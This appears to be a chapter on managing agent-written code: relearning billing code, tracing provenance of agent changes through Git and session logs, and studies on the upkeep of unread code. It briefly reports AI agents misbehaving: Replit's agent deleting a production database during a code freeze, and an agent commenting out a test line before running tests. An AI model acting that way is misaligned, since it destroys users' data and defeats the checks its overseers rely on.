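The first step is to choose which code to relearn, because a team can't relearn all of it. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 670 hours to read a 200,000-line product. Two people could each read 6,000 lines of billing code in 20 hours. Billing is a sensible place to start because mistakes there are expensive and other features depend on it. A report page that nobody understands can wait until someone needs to change it.

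The team should then pause new work on that part, apart from urgent repairs. Suppose each of the two developers can spare five hours a week, enough to read 1,500 lines. They would finish billing in four weeks, or in nearly seven if agents kept adding or rewriting 600 lines a week that both developers also had to read. No study has measured the benefit of such a pause, so the argument for it relies on estimates like this one. Zechner's daily limit is a milder alternative for a team that can't stop work completely.

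While they read, the developers write down the constraints they find and the reason for each. They can look through old pull requests and ask colleagues in support and accounting. For each constraint, they should record whether the reason is confirmed, a guess, or unknown. An agent can help search and draft, but a plausible explanation from an agent is still a guess. If nobody can find a reason for the 90-day limit, the company should decide what the limit should be and record that decision, rather than reconstruct a reason for the old one.

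Most of the evidence for this step is opinion. In Lyu and colleagues' survey, 83.8% said that turning recurring project knowledge into reusable instructions for agents was effective, the highest rating of the 12 practices. Writing more isn't always better. In an exploratory analysis of 27 agent users, Balepur and colleagues found that those whose code had a higher proportion of comments understood it less well. A short note about the payment provider's delay is probably more useful than a comment on every line.

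The developers also add tests that record what the code does now. They run billing on a range of realistic accounts, save the results, and make the tests fail if a later change alters those results. These tests let people tidy code without accidentally changing its behaviour, but they also preserve mistakes. If the pause code gives customers a free month when a pause ends on a billing day, the test will pass only if they still get it. The team should label results as unconfirmed until it knows they are correct, so that the next developer or agent doesn't take them for requirements.

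Osmani points out that nobody can write a test for behaviour they haven't thought of, so these tests will leave gaps. Passing the tests also doesn't show that the team understands the code again. The *Vibe-GUIDE* participants had low comprehension scores on code that passed its tests.

One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees would skip most of this and regenerate the software from its specification and tests. That could work well for a small program whose behaviour is easy to describe. But Osmani objects that no specification captures every decision in the code, and that two engineers given the same one would build systems that behave differently. That objection applies to billing, where the two-second wait would survive only if someone had written it down. Regenerating billing safely therefore requires much of the same recovery work.

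Normal work can resume when at least two people can explain how billing works and diagnose a newly planted fault in reasonable time. One of them should not have written the new notes, so that the exercise also tests whether the notes are useful.

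## Tracing what an agent changed and why

Developers who use old pull requests to relearn how billing works will find only what somebody kept. Provenance is the record of who or what made a change, who requested it, and who approved it. A team needs this record when a customer disputes a bill, when an auditor asks for it, or when the team wants to know whether a fault also exists elsewhere.

For a change made by an agent, an audit has to answer six questions:

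1. What changed, in the code and outside it?
2. Which agent and model made the change?
3. Who gave the instruction, and what was it?
4. What could the agent access?
5. What did anyone check after the last edit?
6. Who approved the change?

### What Git records and what it misses

The command `git blame` finds the commit that last changed a given line. The commit records an author and usually leads to the pull request, with its comments and approvals. When people wrote the code, that was usually enough to find someone who could explain it.

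Git takes the author's name from a setting on the computer, so an agent on a developer's laptop normally commits as the developer. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which agents made all 2,778 commits. Only 464 came from accounts named after agents, and another 324 named an agent as co-author. The other 1,990 (72%) looked like human work because the early sessions had used the Git credentials already on the machine.

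Such commits are hard to identify afterwards. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the agents' labels from commits in 1,226 repositories and trained programs to recognise the agents' work. The best clues were the size of the change and the length of the message, which was typically 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. But agents had made only about 6% of the commits, and at most a third of the commits the programs flagged were by agents.

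A squash merge replaces all the commits on a branch with one, so the agent's lines are no longer recorded separately from the developer's corrections. If several developers start agents through one shared account, the account name doesn't identify who gave the instruction.

Session logs often disappear too. Claude Code keeps them on the developer's computer and deletes most of them after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic. Willison (2025) published a setting that delays deletion by 274 years. But dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing* reports that many users learned of the deletion only when they lost their history.

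Changes to databases and cloud settings may leave no commit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) cites a case from July 2025 in which Replit's agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. To reconstruct such an event, a team needs the session log or the database's records, and those may show only the account the agent borrowed.

### A payment retried twice

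Suppose the subscription company merged a change to its payment code in March. In September, a customer complains that she paid three times for one month. The payment provider had replied slowly, so the program sent the charge twice more, and all three charges went through. The fault is in this line:

```
result = with_retries(provider.charge, attempts=3)
```

A developer investigating a line of code runs `git blame`, which points to a June commit in which an agent reformatted the whole folder. She traces the line further back with `git log -L` and reaches a March commit by her colleague Ben, which squashed 11 commits into one with 640 changed lines and the message "Improve payment reliability". GitHub still lists the original commits on the pull request page, but if Ben had combined them on his laptop before pushing, she couldn't tell which one added the line.

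The commit message includes the pull request's number. If Ben had pushed straight to the main code, there would be no pull request to follow and no record of a review. According to the pull request's description, payments now survive timeouts. GitHub has not yet deleted the detailed check results. But there is no explanation of why the program treats a charge like any other request.

That explanation was in the session log. The commit might include the session's identifier to link it to the log. *Agent-Written Code Needs More Than Git* describes a workflow with such a link, which the developer Danjou built after losing a session. But the identifier is useless without the log, and Claude Code deleted Ben's log in April.

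If the team had kept a copy, she would find Ben's request: "Stop checkout failing when the provider is slow." She would also see that the agent took the number of retries from the repository's instruction file, where someone had written "Retry failed network requests twice." Retrying is sensible when fetching an exchange rate but dangerous when charging a card. Git still has the March version of the instruction file, but without the log she has little reason to look there. She would probably correct one line and leave the instruction in place, along with any other code that agents wrote because of it.

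The log would also show which model Ben used and whether the agent had the provider's test key or its live key. Without the log, she has to ask the provider whether the agent ever charged a real card.

Finally, the pull request shows which colleague approved the change and when, but not whether he noticed the line. If the team had used a shared account for approvals, she wouldn't even know whom to ask.

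### Asking the agent afterwards

She could open a new session and ask why the program retries charges. The agent wouldn't remember what happened in March, so it would read the code, infer a likely reason, such as protection against brief outages, and perhaps never mention the instruction file. If she copied its answer into the project's notes, the next reader might mistake the guess for the recorded reason.

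Reopening the original session would restore the conversation, but the agent would still be generating a new explanation of its change. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers told six frontier models the correct answer to a task about judging authors' ages and asked them to explain their reasoning. They concluded that such explanations are better read as "a genre of plausible text generation" than as a readout of how the model reached its judgment. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models' explanations matched their own decisions more closely, but it also warns against treating these explanations as direct access to the model's reasoning.

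What a model writes while working seems more informative than what it writes afterwards. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested how well different explanations helped someone predict a model's answers. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, and explanations written afterwards helped only modestly. This may be partly because the reasoning often gives away the answer. The experiments didn't involve code, but they suggest that keeping the original log is more useful than questioning the agent later.

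A model can be quite good at finding the reasons for a change when they are in the record. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that infers a developer's intent from the conversation with the agent and the change's title, summary and linked documents. The system doesn't see the code, so it can't simply describe the change. For example, if the agent added a five-second timeout, the intent might be to stop the application hanging. On 121 changes, the system scored 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed and invented intentions against it. The researchers wrote the correct answers from much the same material, so the test doesn't show whether a model can recover reasons that are missing from the record.

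### Labels, accounts and signatures

Teams can preserve provenance in several ways:

| Remedy | What it establishes | Cost | Privacy and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the commit | Someone declared that AI helped | Almost none | Discloses the use of AI, and sometimes the model |
| Separate agent account | Which agent submitted the change, and what that account could access | Accounts and permissions to manage | Anyone who steals its key gains its access |
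| Signed commit | The holder of a key signed exactly this content | Keys to issue and protect | Links the work to a particular key holder |
| Stored session log | The instruction, and what the agent did | Storage, and links to maintain | May contain passwords, customer data and private remarks |
| Written decision | What someone decided, and the reason they gave | A few minutes per decision | Small, if the writer leaves out confidential details |

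*AI Coding Assistants*, the Linux kernel's policy, states that a contribution made with AI help should be labeled with the line "Assisted-by: LLM". A person, not the agent, must add "Signed-off-by", the line that certifies the right to submit the code. That person must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. The policy grew out of a maintainers' meeting in 2025 and shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

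The label originally named the agent and the model version. In July 2026, the maintainer Christian Brauner proposed dropping both because they gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet (2026) circulated the proposal in *coding-assistants* and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the labels. The shorter label is now the rule. It may win over reluctant maintainers, but if one model version turns out to mishandle retries, nobody will be able to use the labels to find its changes.

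Labels also depend on settings, so a missing label is weak evidence that no agent was involved. Horikawa and colleagues note that users can replace Claude Code's label with any text and turn Cursor's off, and that Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot in three consecutive releases.

A separate account for the agent is harder to omit by accident, and the team can give it fewer permissions than a developer has. But the account doesn't identify who instructed the agent, so the pull request should name that person too.

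A commit signature shows that the commit was signed with a particular private key and hasn't changed since. An agent on a developer's laptop may be able to use the developer's key, so the signature doesn't show that the developer wrote or read the code. A squash merge also creates a new commit without the original signatures.

*draft-morrison-identity-attributed-commits-02*, a proposal for an internet standard, separates the person who acted, the program that executed the change and the AI that drafted it. Its signature covers the snapshot of the files instead of the commit, so it can survive a squash. But the snapshot includes every file, so if colleagues merge other work before the squash, the new snapshot will usually differ and the old signature won't match it.

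### Keeping the session log

Several tools now store session logs with the code. One of them, Entire, launched in February with $60 million of funding (Dohmke, 2026, *Hello Entire World*). Whenever someone commits, it copies the instructions, replies and list of changed files to a separate branch. An experimental command finds the prompt behind a line of code. For the payment fault, this command could replace most of the search.

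Git AI, now part of OpenAI, links each line of code to the session and the individual action that produced it. Its developers had to fix cases where squash merges and rebases, which replay commits on top of newer code, lost these links or credited the wrong author. A team should test any such tool with its own way of merging before relying on it.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for tracing code written by agents. Each record gives a file, a range of lines, the model, and the address of the conversation. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google Jules among the format's supporters. The format was still a first draft in November, and it leaves record storage and merge handling up to each tool. It also stores only a link to the conversation, so the reasons for a change are lost if the vendor deletes the conversation. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*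 (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a format that includes the session record itself.

Full logs can expose passwords and personal data. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 working sessions by one developer and found text resembling passwords or access keys in 16. The agent had often repeated secrets in its messages or put them into commands. Entire removes the secrets it detects but warns that it may miss some, and anyone can read the logs if the repository is public. A team can send the logs to a private repository instead. Even there, deleting a customer's name later means rewriting the history and replacing every copy, because Git is designed to keep everything.

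Khan and K S propose a ledger that records events, such as an edit or a test run, without storing prompts, commands or file contents. Each entry has a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the hash before it:

hash*ₙ* = SHA-256(hash*ₙ₋₁* followed by entry*ₙ*)

If someone changes an old entry in the ledger, its hash and all later hashes no longer match. The ledger took up 15.2 MB, compared with 76.1 MB for the full logs, and checking it on a laptop took about a third of a second. Someone who controls the whole file could still recalculate every hash, so the team should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

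The ledger shows what the agent checked. Khan and K S estimate that in 23% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code, it ran no check after its last edit (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%). These are one developer's sessions, and they don't show what he tested by hand. The ledger can't explain the payment fault, because it leaves out Ben's request and the text of the instruction file. A reasonable compromise is to keep the ledger for years and the full logs for a shorter time, with access limited to a few people, though six months would have been too short for payment code.

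Even a complete log may not show why the agent ran a command. *EPISTEME* (2026) gives the example of an agent that comments out a line in a test file and then runs the tests. The log contains the command but not its purpose. The paper proposes that the agent's software refuse to run a command until the model declares what kind of action it is, and then record the effects separately. The declaration is only the model's claim, but an auditor can compare it with the recorded effects.

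### Writing decisions down

People didn't put all their reasons in commit messages either. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) traced the reasons for 63 commits made before coding agents existed. The messages mostly gave the goal, while the need for the change and the rejected alternatives were more often in issue reports and pull requests. In one commit message, the developers of OkHttp, a networking library, announced that they were dropping a feature. They explained only in the linked issues that the feature crashed on some Android phones, and what else they had considered.

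With agents, much of this discussion moves into the session and can be lost with it. *Lore* (2026) proposes recording the important decisions in the commit message as about a dozen structured lines, which are far quicker to read than a transcript. A person should check these lines, because *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written summaries of session logs shortened or obscured how the agent had made its decisions.

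One sentence might have been enough to explain the payment change: "This retries charges as well as reads and assumes the provider ignores repeated requests." It would have saved the investigator most of her search, and a reviewer who knew the provider would probably have objected before the merge.

### Logs from the running program

If nobody kept the history of a change, a team can still learn from what the program records while it runs. A log line for each retry, with the charge, the attempt number and the reason, would have exposed the triple payment the day it happened and helped the company find other affected customers, though it wouldn't show who wanted charges retried or why.

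Agents often fail to write such lines. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) removed the logging and similar statements from 1,223 pieces of code and asked agents to restore them. The agents were better at choosing where to record something than what to record. Without instructions about logging, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.58 out of 1 for placement and 0.29 for content. An explicit request for better logging more than doubled the number of statements, but GPT-5.5's content score fell from 0.36 to 0.26. Examples from the same file raised the score slightly, from 0.36 to 0.38.

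The researchers then had each model build 200 systems made up of small services, and caused 13 types of fault, such as a stopped database or a slow network, for a total of 1,615 faults per model. They counted a fault as visible only if the logs contained explicit evidence of that type of failure. They repeated the test with written guidance based on about 200 commits by experienced engineers.

| Model | Visible faults | Visible faults, systems that ran | Visible faults with guidance |
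|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.95% | 6.56% | 13.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.32% | 8.28% | 7.31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.99% | 20.62% | 16.53% |

Faults that naturally produce an error were easier to see in the logs. Across the three models, the logs showed 20% of stopped services but only 1% of wrong clocks. The closest match to the payment problem was a slow response from another service, which the logs showed in 3 of 51 cases.

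These rates don't show that agents write worse logs than people, because the study didn't run the fault test on systems written by people. The study also counts a fault as invisible if the service handled it and had nothing to report. An ordinary log of every charge might help a developer find the duplicates without meeting the study's definition of a visible fault. Still, a general request for "better logging" is not enough. For important operations such as charging a card, a team should specify what the program must record, then cause a failure and check that the record appears.

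### Change control and legal duties

In some industries, companies have to keep much of this evidence. SOX, the US financial-reporting law that keeps some of Meta's code out of RADAR, requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting. For software that affects the accounts, companies usually record the request, tests and approval for each change, and don't let anyone approve their own work.

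Agents make it less clear whose work a change is. If Ben's agent opens a pull request from its own account and Ben approves it, the record shows two parties although only one person was involved. Giving an agent a separate account helps show where code came from, but it can also weaken the separation between author and approver.

Bhave and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory, treat the person who directs the agent as the author, however much of the code the agent writes. Their fusion-energy software follows NQA-1, a nuclear quality standard that requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. Under the laboratory's rules, the verifier must be a person, so an AI review doesn't count. Each contribution also needs a linked issue that explains its purpose, a label describing the AI's involvement, and the session log.

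The researchers tested these rules on two simulations. In one, the agent copied an omission from the scientific paper it was working from. Human review and extensive testing caught the omission, which the automated checks alone did not catch. The agents also overlooked written instructions in long sessions, so the researchers recommend a Git hook that adds the log to each commit automatically. They also suggest compressing or simplifying older logs because the logs pile up quickly.

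Meta has loosened the separation for some changes. Maddila and colleagues describe a process in which authors review and merge their own changes if automated signals look good, sometimes with a colleague's review afterwards. Meta has attributed no defects to these changes, but it reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes, even though changes selected for good signals would be expected to have a lower rate. Both rates are small, and the teams had volunteered for the trial, so this is weak evidence that self-review caused the difference. Still, these results give a company no reason to loosen the separation for financial code.

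Articles 12 and 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which require automatic logging and human oversight, apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. They don't cover coding agents as such, so a company doesn't take on these duties just by having an agent write its billing code. But if an agent helps build a high-risk credit-scoring system, the finished system has to meet both articles, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

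## What unread code costs after it is merged

One unread line that charges a customer three times doesn't show that unread code generally does harm, and skipping the reading saves time. A team might spend longer on repairs once agents write its code for three reasons, which people often confuse. The agents may write worse code. They may write equally good code, but so much more of it that the number of faults still grows. Or each fault may take longer to repair because nobody knows the code.

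These causes multiply:

repair hours = lines of code × faults per line × hours per fault

A team that spends 10 hours a week on repairs would spend 14.4 if agents added 44% more lines, as Chen and Stratton estimate they do at the average firm. The increase would be the same if the same amount of code contained 44% more faults, or if each fault took 44% longer to fix. If all three happened, the team would spend about 30 hours. Oversight loss can explain the longer repairs and any faults that a careful reader would have caught before the merge, but not the extra lines or the other faults.

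### Five agents and people in the same projects

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared the quality of 37,623 pull requests from 2,807 GitHub repositories, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. Five agents wrote 33,596 of them. People wrote the other 4,027, all in repositories that also had pull requests from agents. Kraishan followed merged changes for 90 days.

| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
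|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 63 | 6.1% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 61 | 14.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 52 | 11.5% |

Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's more often than people's. The other three agents' revert rates did not differ significantly from the human rate. The agents' pooled revert rate was about 7.7%, which is 3.8 points below the human rate. This pooled rate is misleading because Codex's and Devin's rates differ by 8.4 points and Codex wrote about three-quarters of the agents' merged changes.

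All these revert rates look surprisingly high, given that Meta reverted only 0.17% of ordinary changes in the trial that Maddila and colleagues described. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request changed most, so the count may include reverts of other changes to that file. It also misses faulty code that someone rewrote instead of reverting.

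Kraishan also scanned 1.35 million added lines for security smells, which are patterns that often signal a weakness, such as a password written into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code had the highest rate, at 9.5%, but its pull requests were much longer, so each was more likely to contain a smell. Per line, the difference between each agent and people was negligible. The scan worked by matching text, which can't establish that an attacker could exploit the code.

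No agent wrote the most maintainable code on every measure. Codex left fewer overlong lines and "TODO" notes than people did, but its typical change had no comments. Claude Code added more comments but wrote more deeply nested code.

To measure later rework, Kraishan counted commits to the most-changed file after the merge and divided by the size of the pull request. The median was 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. Most of this tenfold advantage comes from the division, because the difference in commit counts before it was negligible. At the median rates, a typical Claude Code pull request of 495 lines would have about 2.5 later commits, and a typical human one of 52 lines would have about 2.8.

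Review also varied by agent. Copilot's pull requests received the most human reviews, an average of 3.6. The median wait for a first human review was 12.6 hours for Claude Code's pull requests and one to four hours for the other agents'. Only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests had any review records, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's, yet projects reverted Codex's changes half as often. This seems to contradict the idea that unreviewed code fails more, but Codex's users may have given it easier tasks or read its code before opening the pull request.

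### Why other results look worse

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found that agents' code was reworked more than people's. From 111,969 pull requests dating from June to August 2025, they sampled 1,560 commits by people and 1,560 by each of five agents, with Google's Jules in place of Cursor. They checked how much of each commit's code had changed after three days, one week and three weeks. Nearly half of the human commits still had all their added lines after three days. The share was lower for every agent, and still was after three weeks.

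The differences were small. Popescu and colleagues report them as Cliff's delta, which is 0 if neither group tends to score higher and −1 if every human commit outscores every agent commit. For survival, the values ranged from −0.05 to −0.14.

A commit counted as altered if even one line changed, which made longer commits less likely to survive. If each line independently had a 1% chance of changing, all 60 lines of the median human pull request in the data would survive 55% of the time, and all 376 lines of the median Claude Code pull request would survive only 2% of the time. Size can't explain the whole difference, though, because Codex's pull requests were about as short as people's and its commits also survived less often.

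The clock also started at the agent's first commit, before any review, so a correction that a reviewer requested before the merge could count as rework, even though it shows that somebody read the code.

Xia and Miller tracked individual lines in 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 for *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026). Developers and agents changed or removed agents' lines at about the same overall rate as people's. But within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. In a feature the size of account pausing, bug fixes would change 24 lines if an agent wrote it, compared with 16 if a person did. The estimated rate of all corrective work was 49% higher for agents' lines, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 112%. Agents' commits also introduced serious security warnings at 1.51 times the human rate per line, a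 less favourable result than Kraishan's.

Many of these disagreements may come from differences in method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied five published designs to the same 854,139 lines and found that changing one methodological choice altered each design's result. They also ran 88 analyses with different combinations of choices, and code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

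Whether Devin's lines changed sooner than people's depended on how uncertainty was calculated. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed Devin's lines changing sooner, but only 3 did once the calculation allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. One commit can rewrite a thousand lines, so counting them as a thousand separate pieces of evidence makes a result look far more certain than it is.

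Xia and Miller allowed for this, but their result on corrective work depends on how a program distinguishes bug fixes from other commits. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found that this result changed with the classifier. Xia and Miller's classifier did, though, agree closely with one author's labels on a sample of 100 commits.

The results also depend on how long a study follows the code. Rahman and Shihab's *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that agents' code had no advantage over human code in the first three weeks, the only period that Popescu and colleagues covered.

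There is little evidence that agents' merged code is generally worse than people's, but some evidence that it needs more bug fixes. Much of the data comes from agents in 2025, so current agents may do better or worse.

### Projects that merge without review

Xia and Miller come closest to testing whether a lack of review does harm. For 177 projects, they estimated how much more often later commits changed agents' lines than people's, then looked for project characteristics that could explain the differences between projects. Each additional 10 percentage points in the share of pull requests merged without review was associated with about 6% more changes to agents' lines relative to people's.

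Extended over the full range, this means a project that reviewed nothing would have 75% more upkeep than one that reviewed everything. The confidence interval runs from 1% to 204%, so the true relationship could be anywhere from almost nothing to very strong. The six project characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

The measure of upkeep includes improvements and new features as well as repairs. A young project that changes direction every month might skip review and rewrite a lot of code, without either causing the other. Xia and Miller write that weaker testing, like missing review, was associated with higher upkeep, though the association for testing was not significant. But in their results, projects where tests made up more of the changed files had higher upkeep.

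GitHub's records also can't fully show who read a change. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer on 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026. It excluded reviews by the author, so a developer who carefully read her own agent's work might not count as a reviewer.

### More code and more faults

The evidence on volume is also mixed. In Chen and Stratton's data, firms that adopted agents wrote much more code but had no significant change in bug reports per developer. If bug reports are a fair measure of faults, faults per line must have fallen. By contrast, Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) found that bugs, incidents and rework rose faster than output in two years of data on 22,000 developers. Faros sells engineering analytics, and its customers may differ from other firms.

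Neither result shows what happens to unread code specifically. Meta's RADAR merges a lot of it with few reverts and incidents, but only after selecting the safest changes.

### A survey of 300 engineering leaders

The most alarming figures come from a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes, sponsored by Undo (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). Undo makes tools that record a program as it runs so that engineers can replay a failure (Deslandes, *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo's CTO isn't worried*, 2026). It therefore benefits if companies believe that debugging has become their main problem.

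The firm questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. All of the companies develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports the main results:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months | 81% |
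| Had an AI hallucination lead to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause | 93% |
| Release no faster than before AI | 79% |
| Engineers' average time spent debugging | 16.9 hours a week |
| Engineers' average time spent producing code | 9.8 hours a week |
| AI-generated code that reaches production before engineers fully understand it | 35% |

The 81% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a large company has many chances to have an incident. If each of a company's 20 teams has an 8% chance of an AI-linked incident in six months, the company has an 81% chance of at least one. The figure also doesn't show how many incidents would have happened if people had written the code.

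Stokel-Walker attributes the long debugging hours largely to code that engineers don't fully understand. The reported answers can't establish that, because they don't include how much time engineers spent debugging before AI. Engineers on old, complex systems may always have spent more time debugging code than writing it. The leaders were also estimating how other people spent their time and how well those people understood the code.

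Even people's estimates of their own time can be badly wrong. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, describes a trial published in July 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but thought it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

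Self-reports are better evidence of things a leader would know directly, such as whether the company has had an outage or releases more often. They can also show that leaders worry about code their teams don't understand, but not how much longer that code takes to repair as a result. The best figures on that still come from Oertel and colleagues' small experiment.

### Failures that unfamiliar code may have caused

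In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport describes an anonymous senior engineer in Silicon Valley who reported in January that he was using only Claude Code and guessed that it had cut a week's task to two days. Months later, the engineer wrote again to say that features he had generated with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again.

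The engineer blamed bugs that were hard to spot in reasonable-looking code. He said that it is hard to understand code someone else wrote, and easy to skip the review when everyone is trying to work faster. He now writes most of his code by hand and uses AI for narrow tasks such as tests and throwaway scripts.

His lack of understanding probably contributed to the crashes, though a careful reviewer might have missed the same bugs. The account leaves out what the bugs were, how long the product was down, and whether unfamiliar code slowed the repair.

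A developer of reinsurance software described a clearer example in a comment on Newport's post. The largest change they made with Claude Code worked for one case and broke all the others. The agent's explanation had sounded sensible and the code looked good. The developer saw how poor the changes were only once they took the time to understand the logic, and had to redo most of the tasks they had given the agent. They now use agents only for low-risk work. The developer still had to learn how the existing system handled its other cases, which was the knowledge missing when the change was made.

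Reading the code doesn't guarantee that knowledge either. Another commenter, a former engineering manager who had returned to programming, spent several days reviewing an agent's bug fix before submitting it. The fix easily passed a strict team review, but a week later the commenter could barely explain it. Nothing broke, but if something had, that review might not have made the repair much faster.

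Replit's agent deleted a database in July 2025, but this is a weaker example of harm from unread code because it was mainly a failure of access control. The agent could not have deleted the database without permission to change it, whether or not its user had read the code.

These anecdotes come from people who had a reason to write in. Other commenters reported good results, mostly on new projects. One said that code written with AI had run in production for months with no more problems than human-written code.

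### When skipping the reading pays

Coding agents also have benefits. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* estimates that AI coding tools save developers an average of 3.9 hours a week. Firms in Chen and Stratton's data submitted more pull requests after adopting agents. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made close to half of the bug fixes to code that agents had written.

The pause feature can show when it pays to leave code unread. All of these values are assumptions:

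- *r*, the time needed to read its 600 lines, is 2 hours.
- *p*, the chance that it contains a serious fault that the automated checks missed, is 5%.
- *c*, the chance that a reader would catch that fault before the merge, is 30%.
- *T*, the time someone who has read the code needs to repair the fault after release, is 4 hours.
- *k*, how many times longer the repair takes someone who hasn't read it, is 2.1. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, this was the ratio between unfamiliar code and code that participants had written with a chatbot.

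If nobody reads the code, the expected repair time is *p* × *k* × *T*. If someone reads it, the expected time is *p* × (1 − *c*) × *T*, ignoring the usually short time needed to fix a fault before the merge. Reading therefore saves

*p* × *T* × (*k* − 1 + *c*)

which is 0.28 hours, or about 17 minutes. It costs two hours, so skipping it is clearly the better choice on these numbers. Other assumptions give different answers:

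| Situation | *p* | *T* | *k* | Repair time saved by reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feature | 5% | 4 h | 2.1 | 0.28 h |
| An agent helps anyone repair it equally fast | 5% | 4 h | 1 | 0.06 h |
| The code has 50% more faults | 7.5% | 4 h | 2.1 | 0.42 h |
| Nobody on the team knows this part of the system | 5% | 4 h | 5 | 0.86 h |
| More faults, harder to diagnose, in a part nobody knows | 7.5% | 12 h | 5 | 3.87 h |

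Reading the code saves more time than it takes only in the last row, where the causes combine. The hypothetical team leaves about 10,300 lines unread each week, equivalent to 17 pause features. Skipping those lines saves 34 hours of reading and adds about 5 hours of repairs if the features are ordinary, or 66 hours if they are all like the one in the last row.

These figures include only developers' time, but customers may receive wrong bills during the repair. At $90 an hour, reading the pause feature costs $180. For an ordinary feature, reading breaks even if the fault costs the company about $550 per hour of repair. A billing fault could easily cost more than that, while a misaligned button would cost almost nothing.

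The repair time is also spread unevenly, which the average doesn't show. With a 5% chance of a serious fault, about 19 in 20 unread features save two hours each and cause no trouble. In the last row, a single repair takes someone who hasn't read the code 60 hours, about as much time as DX would expect AI to save the whole team in a week and a half. A team could skip reading for months without trouble before it learned how long a bad repair takes.

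The value of *k* probably also rises as cognitive debt builds up. One unread feature in a familiar billing system may slow a repair only slightly. After fifty such features, developers may have to learn how billing works before they can look for the fault. The time saved on each feature still looks the same, so a team that works out the break-even point only once will gradually underestimate how much unread code slows repairs. The team could keep its estimate of *k* current by repeating the timed diagnosis of a planted fault every few months in the code where a slow repair would do the most harm.
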